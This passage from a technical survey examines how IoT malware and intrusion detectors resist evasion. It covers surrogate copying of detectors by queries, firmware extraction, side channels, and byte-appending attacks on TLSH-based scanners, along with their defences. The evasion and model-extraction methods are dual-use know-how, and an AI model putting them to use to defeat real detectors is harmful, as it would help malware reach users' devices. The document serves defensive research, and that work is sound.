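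Herzog and colleagues designed a monotonic Android detector, MalSets, that avoids much of the usual loss. It converts each string in an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position, so added strings can raise these values but never lower them. A final layer without negative weights then computes the score. They trained and tested it on a collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. None of five attacks evaded it, even when they added up to 100 fragments of benign code to each app, and it had the highest F1 score under attack of the detectors compared. One of the attackers had full knowledge of the model, but all five could only add content. The researchers also calculated the effect of the fragments on the features instead of rebuilding each app.

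MalSets won't run on a small device because it uses a large text model from OpenAI to convert each string into 3,072 numbers, which take up 12 KB at four bytes each. The model can process strings that were not in the training data. A device could replace the model with a short stored table and still take the largest values, which requires comparisons instead of additions. But the table would have no information about new strings, and Herzog and colleagues' results would not show how well this version detects malware.

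### Forty features that are hard to change

Gimenez and colleagues tested whether a few well-chosen features can be more secure than a long list. They chose 40 features of Windows programs whose values are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of imported functions. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. For each detector, they took 200 malware samples that it had caught and used eight black-box attacks to modify the actual programs while keeping them working.

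In the table, AUC is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 50% is no better than chance. Robustness is the share of the 200 samples that the detector still caught under every attack.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness | AUC, EMBER | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
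| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

Every model was more robust with the 40 features. Ordinary models lost between 1.6 and 5.2 points of AUC, and monotonic trees lost far more. On EMBER, monotonic trees were no more robust than ordinary trees because an attacker can lower many EMBER features as well as raise them. Choosing suitable features mattered more than making the model monotonic.

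Choosing such features by hand takes an expert, so the team also built ERDALT, which learns from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces a call to the system function CreateFile with a call to its equivalent, CreateFileEx, the first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns such combinations, which known attacks can't lower, and passes them to a monotonic neural network. Because the layer is linear, the effects of several transformations add up, so if none of them lowers the layer's output, no sequence of them can either. This guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every transformation the attacker can use.

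On EMBER, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%, both better than the ordinary neural network. A simpler method reached an AUC of 95.2% and a robustness of 100% by discarding every feature that any of 1,033 example attacks had lowered and training a random forest on the rest. This method would suit a small device better because it also reduces the number of features.

These results need stronger tests. With no successful evasions in 200 samples, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Each attack had only 60 seconds per sample, and none was a white-box attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) shows how misleading earlier tests can be. One Android defence had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 attacks, but the paper's new white-box attack evaded it in 94.56% of cases.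 That attack was in feature space, so the figure may overstate how often real malware would evade the defence.

Relying on the 40 features also means assuming that the attacker lacks the malware's source code, which is a weak assumption for IoT malware because Mirai's author published its code in 2016. Gimenez and colleagues did not measure memory use or running time on a device. Counting sections and imports should take little computation, but computing a section's entropy requires reading the whole section. Most embedded devices don't run Windows programs, so designers would have to find equivalent features for Linux files and repeat the tests.

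### Smaller models from divide-and-conquer learning

Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, claim that their method, SCAL, makes models more robust and up to 257 times smaller. SCAL groups similar types of traffic, such as several kinds of denial-of-service attack. A first classifier assigns each packet to a group, and that group's decision tree identifies the exact type.

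The figure of 257 comes from a dataset of IoT traffic on which SCAL did not divide the problem, so divide-and-conquer does not explain the reduction in size. It compares a 46.6 MB random forest with a 0.18 MB decision tree that had almost the same F1 score (0.859 for the forest and 0.860 for the tree). On the other three datasets, SCAL did divide the problem, and its models were 34 to 82 times smaller than the forests and had higher F1 scores.

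The evidence for robustness is weak. Zhou and colleagues used one black-box attack, which repeatedly changes random groups of input values, and they report no check that the altered packets would still work as attacks. The attack considerably lowered every classifier's F1 score. SCAL did as well as the others or better, even though the attacker knew about its two-stage structure. On the IoT data, five classifiers kept high accuracy under attack only because they labelled nearly everything benign, which was correct for over 95% of the traffic.

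SCAL also doesn't reduce the number of features. Its input is 1,500 bytes of packet contents plus four other values. A microcontroller can hold one such packet, but the ESP32 library that Ieropoulos and colleagues used supplies only headers. Encryption is another obstacle, since neither SCAL nor the random forest could learn to classify the encrypted traffic in one of the datasets.

The experiments ran on a server processor with 250 GB of memory. The IoT tree has about 250 nodes, so at eight bytes per node it could fit in about 2 KB. The other SCAL models took between 2.5 and 125 MB, which is too much for a microcontroller. Pruning reduced the largest to 177 nodes without reducing accuracy, though its F1 score fell because it became worse at recognising rare attacks. Zhou and colleagues do not report testing attacks on the pruned trees, the versions most likely to fit on a small device.

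## How attackers copy a deterministic detector

A deterministic detector always gives the same output for the same input, so each output permanently rules out some of the decision rules the detector might be using. An attacker who collects enough outputs can work out the rule or train a surrogate model that almost always matches it.

### From one threshold to a boundary

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a device sends at least τ packets in a minute, where τ is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The attacker first makes the device send 512 packets in a minute. An alarm means τ is at most 512, and no alarm means it is at least 513. Either way, 512 possible values remain. Each further test halves the remaining values, so after ten tests only one is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Finding a threshold among a million values would take 20 tests. The search relies on the detector always giving the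 same result for the same traffic, since a random result could lead the attacker to discard the half that contains τ.

A linear detector with several features needs more tests, but not many more. Suppose that it raises an alarm when w·x ≥ t and that all its weights are positive. The attacker starts from a benign input x₀ and raises feature i alone until the alarm goes off. The increase this takes is

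cᵢ = (t − w·x₀) / wᵢ.

The numerator is the same for every feature, so the increases reveal the ratios between the weights. If one feature has to rise by 20 and another by 60, the first has three times the weight of the second. With ten features and 1,024 possible increases for each, an attacker can recover the whole rule in about 100 tests, apart from rounding errors.

Side-effect features make this method harder to use on real programs and connections. Decision trees and neural networks also have boundaries with many steps or curves, which a few points can't determine. Attackers therefore usually train a surrogate model on the detector's outputs for many ordinary inputs.

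Some attacks don't need a full copy of the detector. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a proof that attackers can find nearly optimal evasive inputs without learning the whole boundary. The proof applies when one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear detectors meet this condition.

### Copying a hardware malware detector

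In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues tested whether an attacker could copy hardware malware detectors without knowing how they worked. They ran 3,000 malicious and 554 benign Windows programs in a virtual machine and recorded up to 15 million instructions from each. They trained the victim detectors on 60% of the programs and the attacker's surrogate detectors on another 20%. They used the last 20% to measure how often surrogate and victim agreed.

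The attacker could run programs on a machine with the detector and see its verdicts, but not its scores. They did not know its model type, how many instructions it observed before each decision, or which features it used. They did have a list of candidate features that included the right ones: the frequencies of certain instructions, the distances between successive memory addresses, and counts of events such as taken branches.

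To find the length of the observation window, the team trained surrogates on windows of between 5,000 and 19,000 instructions. Agreement with the victim peaked at 10,000, its actual setting, for all three types of surrogate. Agreement was also highest when the surrogate used the same kind of feature as the victim, which let the team identify the features too. An attacker who knows neither setting can try all 24 combinations of eight windows and three kinds of feature.

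With the right settings, a small neural network copied a logistic-regression detector, which is linear, with less than 1% error for every kind of feature. By comparison, a surrogate that called every program malicious would have roughly 16% error in copying an accurate detector, because about 84% of the programs were malware. Neural detectors were somewhat harder to copy, and a linear surrogate could not reproduce their curved decision boundaries.

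The attacker's share of the data was about 711 programs. If the detector gives a verdict on every window of 10,000 instructions, the attacker can collect up to about a million verdicts from these programs. Someone who owns the device can easily spare the time to run that many windows, since a processor that executes 100 million instructions per second would need less than two minutes, not counting the time to load and restart programs.

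The experiment gave the attacker an advantage by drawing the attacker's programs from the same collection as the victim's training data. The recordings came from desktop programs run under a software monitoring tool, so they lack the measurement noise of counters on an embedded chip.

### Why a learnable detector can be copied

Learning theory explains why these copies were so accurate. Let H be a class of rules, such as all linear rules on ten features, and let e_H be the lowest error of any rule in H. H is efficiently learnable if, for any ε, δ > 0, some algorithm finds a rule with error at most e_H + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the running time must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

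The defender learns from examples labelled malicious or benign, and the attacker can run the same kind of algorithm on examples labelled with the detector's verdicts. If the attacker's class of rules contains the detector's rule, then e_H = 0 for the attacker, because that rule matches every verdict. Vorobeychik and Li, whose proof Khasawneh and colleagues use, concluded that an attacker can efficiently copy a detector that the defender can efficiently learn. The attacker's task may even be easier than the defender's, because a linear rule can perfectly reproduce a linear detector even if no linear rule perfectly separates malware from benign programs.

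A standard result gives a sufficient number of answers when H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, and the surrogate matches every answer collected:

m ≥ [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

A linear detector with ten weights and a threshold, each stored in 8 bits, is one of at most 2⁸⁸ possible rules. To copy it with 99% agreement and 99% confidence (ε = δ = 0.01), an attacker needs about 6,600 answers from it. This number grows roughly in proportion to the bits in the model, so compact models tend to take fewer answers to copy. For a 26 KB neural network like the one on the ESP32, the formula gives about 14 million. That is a cautious upper limit, and practical attacks often produce a rougher copy from far fewer answers.

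A more complex model is therefore harder to copy, but attackers can still copy it. The same is true of a detector that combines several models by majority vote. Khasawneh and colleagues point out that such a detector is still deterministic, so an attacker can copy the whole group as one rule.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must see the detector's verdicts. Without them, copying becomes NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. A purchased device may show its verdict by blocking a program or, like the ESP32 detector, lighting an LED. A detector that reports only to a central server reveals less, but if it sends a report only when it finds malware, an attacker who watches for the transmission may still be able to infer the verdict, even if the report is encrypted.

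The attacker must also measure the detector's features, or others that closely predict them. If a detector uses the packet rate and the number of failed logins, but the attacker records only the packet rate, two inputs with the same packet rate can receive different verdicts. No surrogate built on packet rate alone can match both, however many queries the attacker makes. Khasawneh and colleagues modelled their candidate features on earlier detectors, so their attack is most realistic against designs that follow published research.

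Finally, the guarantee covers only inputs similar to those the attacker has tested. Evasive malware is unusual by design, so a surrogate that matches the detector on 99% of ordinary programs may not match it on modified malware. An attacker with the device can test some modified malware on it and add the results to the surrogate's training data.

*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) tested query-based copying on commercial microcontroller boards. The targets were 8-bit image classifiers, one for ten kinds of object and one for detecting people. A second microcontroller replaced the camera, fed in images and read the predicted class from an output pin. After 50,000 queries, the copies agreed with the targets on 79% to 84% of images. The team timed 1,000 queries and calculated that 50,000 would take 0.5 to 3.4 hours, depending on the board and model.

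Low precision did not prevent copying. Copies of the low-precision models agreed with their targets about as often as copies of full-precision versions did. But the copies were rough. For the person detector, agreement was at most 82%, and random guessing would give 50%. The attacker also had images from the target's training set, which a real attacker might not have. Still, some images altered to fool the copies also fooled the originals.

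The hardware malware detectors were probably easier to copy because their inputs were short lists of numbers, whereas an image has thousands of pixel values. A traffic detector with ten features is closer to the malware detectors in this respect.

### Reading the model from the device

An attacker who can read the firmware can copy the detector without querying it. The firmware normally contains both the model and the code that computes its features, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the features. If they interpret the firmware correctly, they get an exact copy instead of an approximation.

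Some manufacturers offer firmware for download. In other cases, an attacker who has the device can read the firmware through a debugging port that the manufacturer left open, or directly from the memory chip. *TinyML Security*, a survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, cites Vasile and colleagues, who found such openings in products from Amazon, Google, LG, Samsung and Asus.

If the chip blocks direct reading, the attacker can try side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its power use, electromagnetic emissions and running time. *TinyML Security* describes how Batina and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements from two kinds of microcontroller to recover a neural network's weights, activation functions, and number of layers and neurons.

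Side channels may also reveal scores that a detector is meant to hide. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an attack on the function that turns a network's internal scores into probabilities. The attacker needs an oscilloscope and their own copy of that function to practise on, but doesn't need to know the network's structure. On devices that run several programs, malicious software may be able to observe the model's memory use without such equipment. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) identifies cache and memory access patterns as the main source of these software side channels.

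Manufacturers can make extraction harder, but the strongest protections are often too demanding for small chips. The overheads below come from the *TinyML Security* survey.

| Protection | Purpose | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Readout protection | Blocks access to stored firmware through debugging ports | A standard feature of STM32 chips, but on some small ones it doesn't cover working memory |
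| Execute-only memory | Lets the processor run code but not read it as data | As little as 512 bytes on some small chips |
| Secured updates | Authenticate new firmware and, as an option, encrypt it | About 55 KB of storage, including network software |
| Memory encryption | Makes copied memory unreadable | Probably too much computation and power for microcontrollers |
| Masking | Mixes random values into the computation to hide side channels | In the worst case, over 7 times the processor cycles and 11 times the working memory |
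| Constant-time functions | Make running time independent of the data | Multiplications take about twice as long |

Readout protection is the sensible starting point because the chip already includes it. Execute-only memory is less useful for a detector. It could protect a small decision tree written as program code, but not a table of neural-network weights, because the processor has to read the weights as data.

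The other overheads matter on small devices. Secured updates would use between a fifth and half of the program storage on Bormann's class 1–2 devices. If masking had its worst-case overhead on the CITADEL jamming detector, decision time would rise from 9.4 to about 66 milliseconds, and working memory from 17 to 187 KB. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes a narrower countermeasure that gives one common activation function a constant running time for 8-bit inputs. This addresses timing leaks but leaves other side channels open.

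None of these measures stops an attacker from testing malware on a purchased device and recording the verdicts. They are most useful when the verdicts are hidden or when the attacker would otherwise struggle to identify the features the detector uses.

### AI agents and firmware analysis

An attacker who has the firmware still has to find the detector in it and work out what the code does. Studies from 2026 suggest that AI agents are making this kind of work easier, although the agents in these studies looked for software flaws or changed how devices worked, and did not extract detectors.

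Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude models and conventional tools to examine ten pieces of networking software for embedded devices. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026), the work took about 90 hours, mostly spent checking the results, compared with roughly nine months for an earlier manual analysis. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 to run. These figures exclude building the system, and the two investigations covered different software. Compiled code, the form in which an attacker usually gets firmware, cost about six times as much to inspect as source code.

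Another case is closer to what someone attacking a detector would have to do. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* reports that Chaz Schlarp used Claude Opus 5 to analyse and modify the firmware of devices including a webcam and a microphone. Schlarp downloaded the firmware from the manufacturers. The agent worked for 13 hours on five products and needed just under 100 prompts. This is one security engineer's account of his own work, so it is weak evidence of how an unskilled attacker would do.

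Agents do much worse when they have to run firmware outside its device. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, not including Opus 5, on 30 known flaws in IoT firmware. Given a flaw's identifier, the agents had to find the firmware, run it and trigger the flaw. Each model had three attempts per flaw, but only 5.3% of the 150 model-flaw pairs succeeded. Running the firmware was a major obstacle, and in 45.3% of attempts the agents used a simulation instead. This matters less to an attacker copying a detector, who may only need to extract the model and the feature code. Some agents also had trouble obtaining the firmware, which would stop that attacker too.

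Human supervision is still useful. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), an agent wrongly reported an encryption flaw in a device's Bluetooth software and recognised its mistake only after a person asked it to check. The agents were also less effective without specialised tools, because they could not keep enough of the firmware in view at once. A person copying a detector can easily check the result by comparing the extracted model's verdicts with the device's.

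Manufacturers could respond by obfuscating the firmware, which means making its code harder to understand without changing what it does. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* found that heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and money that Claude Opus 4.6 needed to analyse test programs. On a microcontroller, the extra code would also leave less storage and processor time for the detector.

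### Keeping the features secret

A designer can also try to keep the features secret. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2014) considered this in *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features*, for an anomaly detector that monitors the processor activity of desktop programs. Their processor could count hundreds of kinds of event, but only four at a time in their setup. They assumed that the attacker knew how the detector modeled the events but not which four it used.

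They calculated how many models a designer could choose from. With ten candidate events and four options for the number of consecutive samples in each decision, there are

C(10,4) × 4 = 210 × 4 = 840

possible models. With 20 candidate events, there are 19,380. Tang and colleagues suggest varying the choice over time, but the same numbers show how little protection a single secret choice provides. An attacker can collect the detector's verdicts once and train a surrogate for every possibility on their own computer. At one minute each, 840 surrogates take 14 hours. The larger set takes about 13.5 days, or less than a day on 16 computers.

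The attacker also has to record every candidate event. If the processor counts four at a time, measuring 20 events takes five runs of each program. This extra work grows slowly compared with the number of possible models.

Tang and colleagues also propose a detector that uses events the chip maker has never published. This is stronger secrecy because attackers can't train a surrogate on events they can't measure. Tang and colleagues compare the idea to the power controllers in Intel and AMD processors, which use undisclosed activity data and have proved hard to reverse-engineer, but they did not build or test such a detector. It would offer less protection if public events predicted the secret ones well. For example, if a secret event closely tracks cache misses, a surrogate that uses cache misses may still be accurate.

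The detector would also have to run in a separate part of the chip. If ordinary firmware selected the secret event by its number, an attacker who read the firmware could use the same number to measure that event. Most IoT device makers buy their processors, so they would need a chip maker to build this feature.

Keeping the detector's choice of events secret may not stop an attacker who can make all of the malware's event counts look more normal. Tang and colleagues describe an attack that does this by mixing malicious code with benign code from the protected program. They did not try the attack and expect it to be very difficult, partly because the code that first exploits a flaw often has to fit in a few hundred bytes. Malware that already runs as a separate program on a router has much more room.

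## Malware scanners that compare files

A group at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics built several malware scanners for IoT devices that inspect a program file before it runs. The scanners use features derived from TLSH, a public hash function. Anyone can compute these features, so keeping them secret is not an option. The group also attacked its own scanners and tried to repair them, and its papers cover how well the scanners work, how they fail and the drawbacks of the repairs.

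### How TLSH summarises a file

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 converts a file into a short digest that changes completely if a single byte changes. A similarity hash gives similar files similar digests. Oliver, Cheng and Chen published TLSH in 2013, and Nagy, Sándor and colleagues, in *Similarity-based Malware Detection on Embedded IoT Devices*, describe the calculation in four steps:

1. A window of five bytes slides through the file. At each position, the bytes in the window determine which of 128 counters, called buckets, go up.
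2. The program finds the quartiles of the counts, q₁, q₂ and q₃, which divide the buckets into four groups of roughly equal size.
3. It writes a three-byte header that contains a checksum, a value L based on the file's length, and two ratios calculated from the quartiles.
4. It records each bucket's group in two bits.

The whole hash takes 3 + (128 × 2)/8 = 35 bytes, however long the file is.

Suppose the quartiles are 10, 14 and 20. A bucket with a count of 17 falls in the third group and gets the binary code 10. If a small edit to the file raises the count to 19, the code stays the same, which is why similar files have similar hashes. If the count rises to 21 and the quartiles don't move, the code becomes 11.

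The hash therefore measures how common certain short byte patterns are in a file relative to others. It contains almost no information about their order and none about what the program does. Joining two identical copies of a file would roughly double every count and every quartile, so the bucket codes would hardly differ, although the length value would change.

A comparison program converts the differences between two files' hashes into a score. Zero means the files are almost identical, and higher scores mean greater differences. Differences in the hash headers add more to the score than differences in the buckets (Sándor, 2023, *Improving the robustness of similarity-based IoT malware detection methods against adversarial samples*).

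### SIMBIoTA: a short list of known malware

SIMBIoTA stores the hashes of some known malware on the device. If h(x) is the hash of a new file, hᵢ is a stored hash and d is the difference score, SIMBIoTA raises an alarm when

minᵢ d(h(x), hᵢ) < 40.

The scanner flags a file if it is similar enough to even one known piece of malware. *PATRIoTA*, by Sándor, Nagy and Buttyán, reports that the designers chose a threshold of 40 because known malware formed the clearest clusters at that value.

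The device doesn't need a hash for every known sample, because malware from the same family tends to share much of its code. A server collects the samples and picks a list of representatives, so that every sample is either on the list or similar to one that is. It adds a new sample only if no existing representative is similar enough. In one test, the list for 2,921 samples took up between 8,365 and 9,030 bytes. At 35 bytes per hash, that is about 250 hashes, or roughly one for every 12 samples.

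Nagy and colleagues tested SIMBIoTA on 47,924 malicious files and 14,119 benign ones, all for ARM and MIPS processors, which are common in embedded devices. They simulated weekly updates from January 2018 to September 2019. Each week, they gave the server 10% of the new malware and used the other 90% to measure detection. SIMBIoTA caught about 90% of new malware and raised no false alarms. An update to the device took less than 200 bytes.

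This is a realistic test because the scanner has to detect malware that appeared after its last update. However, the malware is now at least seven years old. The scanner caught most of the new samples because they were similar to earlier ones, so its detection rate would be lower in a week when attackers released mostly new code.

### SIMBIoTA-ML: a forest trained on hashes

SIMBIoTA-ML replaces the list of hashes with a random forest. It extracts 131 features from each hash (the length value, the two quartile ratios and the 128 bucket codes) and leaves out the checksum. The server trains the forest's ten decision trees on equal numbers of malicious and benign files, then sends the forest to the device.

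| | SIMBIoTA | SIMBIoTA-ML |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on the device | Hashes, under 10 KB in total | Forest, growing from about 40 to 150 KB |
| New malware detected | About 90% | About 95% |
| Benign files flagged | None | About 1% |
| Time to decide once the file has a hash | Microseconds, rising with the number of hashes | A little over 1 millisecond, nearly constant |

The forest misses about half as much new malware as SIMBIoTA, but the exact gap is uncertain because the reported detection rates for SIMBIoTA differ. For SIMBIoTA's original evaluation, Sándor and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 95% on previously unseen malware, while Nagy and colleagues cite about 90%. In Nagy and colleagues' own weekly results, SIMBIoTA reached 90% to 95% only in the second half of the period.

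A false-positive rate of 1% matters less here than for a detector that checks traffic all day, because a router rarely receives new programs. If it receives one a week, the owner can expect a false alarm about once every two years. But a firmware update with 300 programs would trigger about three false alarms. The manufacturer can prevent this by scanning its own firmware with each new forest before release, but it can't do the same for programs that owners install themselves.

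Nagy and colleagues present the forest's nearly constant running time as an advantage for devices with real-time tasks. SIMBIoTA stops when it finds a similar hash, but it must check the whole list for a benign file, so its running time varies and grows with the list. The forest always uses the same model. However, both scanners must first hash the file, which takes longer for larger files. Sándor measured 1.5 to 2 milliseconds for the forest's decision and found that hashing made the total time depend strongly on file size. A designer with a real-time deadline therefore still has to limit the size of the files the device scans.

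The forest would probably be smaller and faster if it were written for a device. The researchers used a Python library and measured the forest's size by saving it as a Python object, which is not a compact format. Sándor later limited each tree to six levels of tests, which halved the forest's size with practically no loss of detection. Ten such trees have at most 10 × 127 = 1,270 nodes. At eight bytes per node, they would take about 10 KB, no more than SIMBIoTA's list, and each decision would need at most 60 comparisons. This is an estimate, as nobody in the group reports building such a version.

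### What happens when the attacker adds bytes

The Budapest group tested two attacks that add bytes to the end of a malicious file. The processor never runs these bytes, so the malware works as before, but TLSH still counts them. Chunker adds bytes taken from the malware itself, and Disguiser adds a complete benign program. Both are problem-space attacks because they produce actual files. The attacker knows that the scanner uses TLSH but not which hashes or forest it stores, and doesn't need to query the scanner.

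A simple formula explains both attacks. Let m be the frequencies of byte patterns in the malware, a the frequencies in the added bytes, and s the malware's share of the finished file. Apart from a few windows where the two parts meet, the frequencies in the finished file are

f = s·m + (1 − s)·a.

TLSH records only which patterns are more common than others in f. It can't separate the bytes that run from those that don't.

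Chunker makes the patterns in one part of the malware more common. This moves enough buckets to a different group that the modified file scores 40 or more against the original. SIMBIoTA stores the hash of the original or of something similar, so it usually misses the modified file. Sándor and colleagues report a detection rate close to zero.

SIMBIoTA-ML caught nearly all of these files when the original malware was larger than 50 KB, even when the researchers raised the required difference from 40 to 60. The forest's trees test individual buckets rather than the distance from any particular sample, and some tests can give the same result after many other buckets have changed. The added bytes also come from malware, so they don't make the file more like a benign program.

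Detection rates were much lower for malware under 50 KB. Small files have low bucket counts, so a few added bytes can move many buckets to a different group. Sándor notes that this effect is especially strong in files under 1 KB. Across all sizes, SIMBIoTA-ML's accuracy fell from about 99% on the original test files to about 93% on Chunker's files (Sándor, Nagy and Buttyán, 2023, *Increasing the Robustness of a Machine Learning-based IoT Malware Detection Method*).

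Disguiser evaded both scanners almost completely. The benign program is much larger than the malware, so s is small and f is close to the frequencies of the benign program. SIMBIoTA therefore finds no similar malware in its list. SIMBIoTA-ML receives features like those it learned to classify as benign, so its accuracy on these files was close to zero. Sándor suggests that it may have caught the few it did for the same reason it sometimes flags benign files by mistake.

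These results cover only modified files that reached the intended hash difference, so they overstate how often an attempt would succeed. Chunker reached it for 91% to 98% of the ARM malware, depending on file size. For Disguiser, 4,732 of 30,000 possible pairs of malicious and benign ARM files met the conditions when the malware was small, but only 237 of 30,000 did when it was large. These lower rates offer little protection, because an attacker needs just one pair that works and can check the hashes on an ordinary computer.

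Disguiser also makes the file several times larger. That could prevent the attack on a router with only a few megabytes of free storage, but Nagy and colleagues did not test it on devices. A limit on file size would help only if the device refused to run larger files. If the device ran them unscanned, the limit would make evasion easier.

A monotonic detector would lose its guarantee if it used TLSH features, because adding bytes to a file can lower some of them. If the added bytes raise some bucket counts enough to raise the quartiles, a bucket whose count stays the same can drop to a lower group.

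### Packed and obfuscated malware

Malware authors can also use packing, which compresses or encrypts the program until it runs, or obfuscation, which rewrites its code. Both can change bytes throughout the file. Nagy and colleagues left these methods out of their attack tests because an obfuscated sample looks like new malware to the scanner, and they had already measured detection of new malware.

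This argument is weak. The new malware in the tests came from ordinary collections, and much of it resembled earlier samples. An attacker who obfuscates a file to evade the scanner can keep changing it until it no longer resembles any known malware. A detection rate of 95% on ordinary new malware therefore doesn't show how well the scanner would detect this attacker's files.

Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues studied this problem across a wider range of detectors in *Systematically Evaluating the Robustness of ML-based IoT Malware Detection Systems* (2022). In a 2021 preprint, the same group had found most IoT malware detectors vulnerable to packing, padding with extra bytes, and stripping, which removes information a program doesn't need to run.

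### PATRIoTA: hashing parts of a file

PATRIoTA responds to added bytes by hashing parts of a file separately. The original malware is still present in a file made by Chunker or Disguiser, so most of its parts still have the same hashes. The server splits known malware into parts of equal size and selects representative hashes, as for SIMBIoTA. The device splits each new file in the same way. It raises an alarm when at least r parts are similar to stored ones:

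number of parts xⱼ with minᵢ d(h(xⱼ), hᵢ) < τ ≥ r.

For ARM files, Sándor and colleagues chose parts of 4 KB, a difference threshold τ of 65 and r = 2. For MIPS files, they chose parts of 8 KB, τ = 60 and r = 4. Parts of 1 or 2 KB would have produced too many hashes for the server to handle.

Raising r reduces false alarms but misses more malware. In a small trial, about 40 of the 1,800 malicious ARM files in the test set contained no part similar to a stored one, so PATRIoTA would have missed them at any value of r. Requiring three similar parts (r = 3) would have raised the number missed to about 120. With r = 1, a single piece of code that malware shares with a benign program would trigger a false alarm. Sándor and colleagues therefore used the smallest r that kept false positives below 1%.

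PATRIoTA's accuracy on ordinary files was 98.5% for ARM and 98.2% for MIPS. On files made by Chunker and Disguiser, it was about 98% and 95%. The team also tested an attack by Fuchs that changes unused areas inside the malware without changing its size. SIMBIoTA caught 17% of these files. PATRIoTA caught 98%, because the attack changes only a small area and most parts of the file still match.

This protection takes much more storage. The hashes take 334 to 372 KB for ARM and 112 to 139 KB for MIPS, compared with less than 10 KB for SIMBIoTA. Scans also take longer. A benign ARM file of 100 KB has 25 parts, and the device may have to compare each with about 10,000 stored hashes, for a total of about 250,000 comparisons. SIMBIoTA needs about 250 for the same file. Malicious files usually take less time because the scan stops once it has found enough similar parts.

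False alarms are a more serious problem on devices that run statically linked programs. Such a program contains its own copy of the library code it uses, and malware may contain the same code. PATRIoTA flagged 15% of 118 benign statically linked ARM programs and 6% of 64 such MIPS programs, rates that Sándor and colleagues consider unacceptable. A manufacturer could remove the hashes of common library parts from the malware list, but this would leave fewer parts for recognising malware that uses those libraries.

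All three attacks were also designed for scanners that hash the whole file. None came from an adaptive attacker who knew that PATRIoTA compares parts of files. Such an attacker would have to change most of the malware, which takes more work than adding bytes to the end, but packing tools already make such changes. The results show that PATRIoTA resists attacks that leave most of the malware intact, but provide no evidence that it resists attacks that change most of it.

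### Training on modified malware

The group's other fix is adversarial training, which adds evasive examples to the training data and labels them malicious. Sándor and colleagues made these examples only from malware in the training set, because a real antivirus company would not have the attacker's other samples.

Training on Chunker's files raised SIMBIoTA-ML's accuracy on new Chunker files from about 93% to 99%. For Disguiser, the researchers trained on files from a simplified version, LooseDisguiser, which adds a benign program but doesn't check the resulting hash. Accuracy on new LooseDisguiser files rose from almost zero to about 97%. The retrained forest was also much better at detecting files from the full Disguiser.

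Adversarial training adds little to the device's workload. Training on Chunker's files made the forest 10% larger, and training on LooseDisguiser's made it 20% larger, but decision times barely changed. Training takes longer, but it runs on the server, which has far more computing power than the device.

The table compares the scanners on ARM files. The figures for SIMBIoTA-ML with adversarial training come from two separately trained forests, so they don't show that one forest can resist both attacks.

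| Scanner | Storage on the device | Chunker files detected | Disguiser files detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMBIoTA | 8–9 KB | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| SIMBIoTA with modified malware on its list | Not reported | 92% | 86% |
| SIMBIoTA-ML | Up to about 150 KB | About 93% | Close to 0% |
| SIMBIoTA-ML with adversarial training | 10–20% more than without it | About 99% | About 97% (LooseDisguiser) |
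| PATRIoTA | 334–372 KB | About 98% | About 98% |

SIMBIoTA improves less from the same idea, especially on MIPS files, where its detection of Disguiser files reached only 67%. This is probably because its list can only match files similar to stored examples, and an attacker can choose from a huge number of benign programs. A forest, by contrast, can learn patterns that many of these combinations share.

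Disguiser does the same thing as LooseDisguiser with one extra check, so the test by Sándor and colleagues shows only that the training works against a close variant. They argue that the test represents a realistic case in which the defender doesn't know the attacker's exact method, but it doesn't show how well the forest would perform against a different kind of attack, such as changes inside the malware.

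The forest also has a limit that training cannot remove. As the benign program grows, the malware's share s approaches zero and the bucket codes approach those of the benign program alone. If all 131 features become identical, the forest has to give both files the same answer, so it either misses the malware or flags the benign program. PATRIoTA avoids this limit because the hashes of the malware's own parts don't depend on how much the attacker adds after them.

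Adversarial training could also increase false positives, because it trains the forest to flag files that consist mostly of benign code. Sándor and colleagues report only a slight fall in accuracy on the original test files. However, their ARM collection contains about six times as many malicious files as benign ones, so overall accuracy could stay high even if false positives rose substantially. A manufacturer should measure the false-positive rate separately before choosing this defence.

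### Detectors based on program graphs

Some IoT malware detectors analyse a program's structure instead of its raw bytes. They often use a control-flow graph, in which each node is a block of instructions that run one after another and each edge is a possible jump from one block to the next. Others use a graph of which functions call each other. The model may receive the whole graph or a short list of features, such as the number of nodes and the average distance between them.

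Bytes added after the end of a program usually don't change its graph, because no instruction leads to them. Chunker and Disguiser would therefore have little effect on a detector that analyses only reachable code. But an attacker can make the graph more like a benign program's by adding code blocks that appear reachable but never run. Like TLSH, the detector is vulnerable because it counts content that has no effect on what the malware does.

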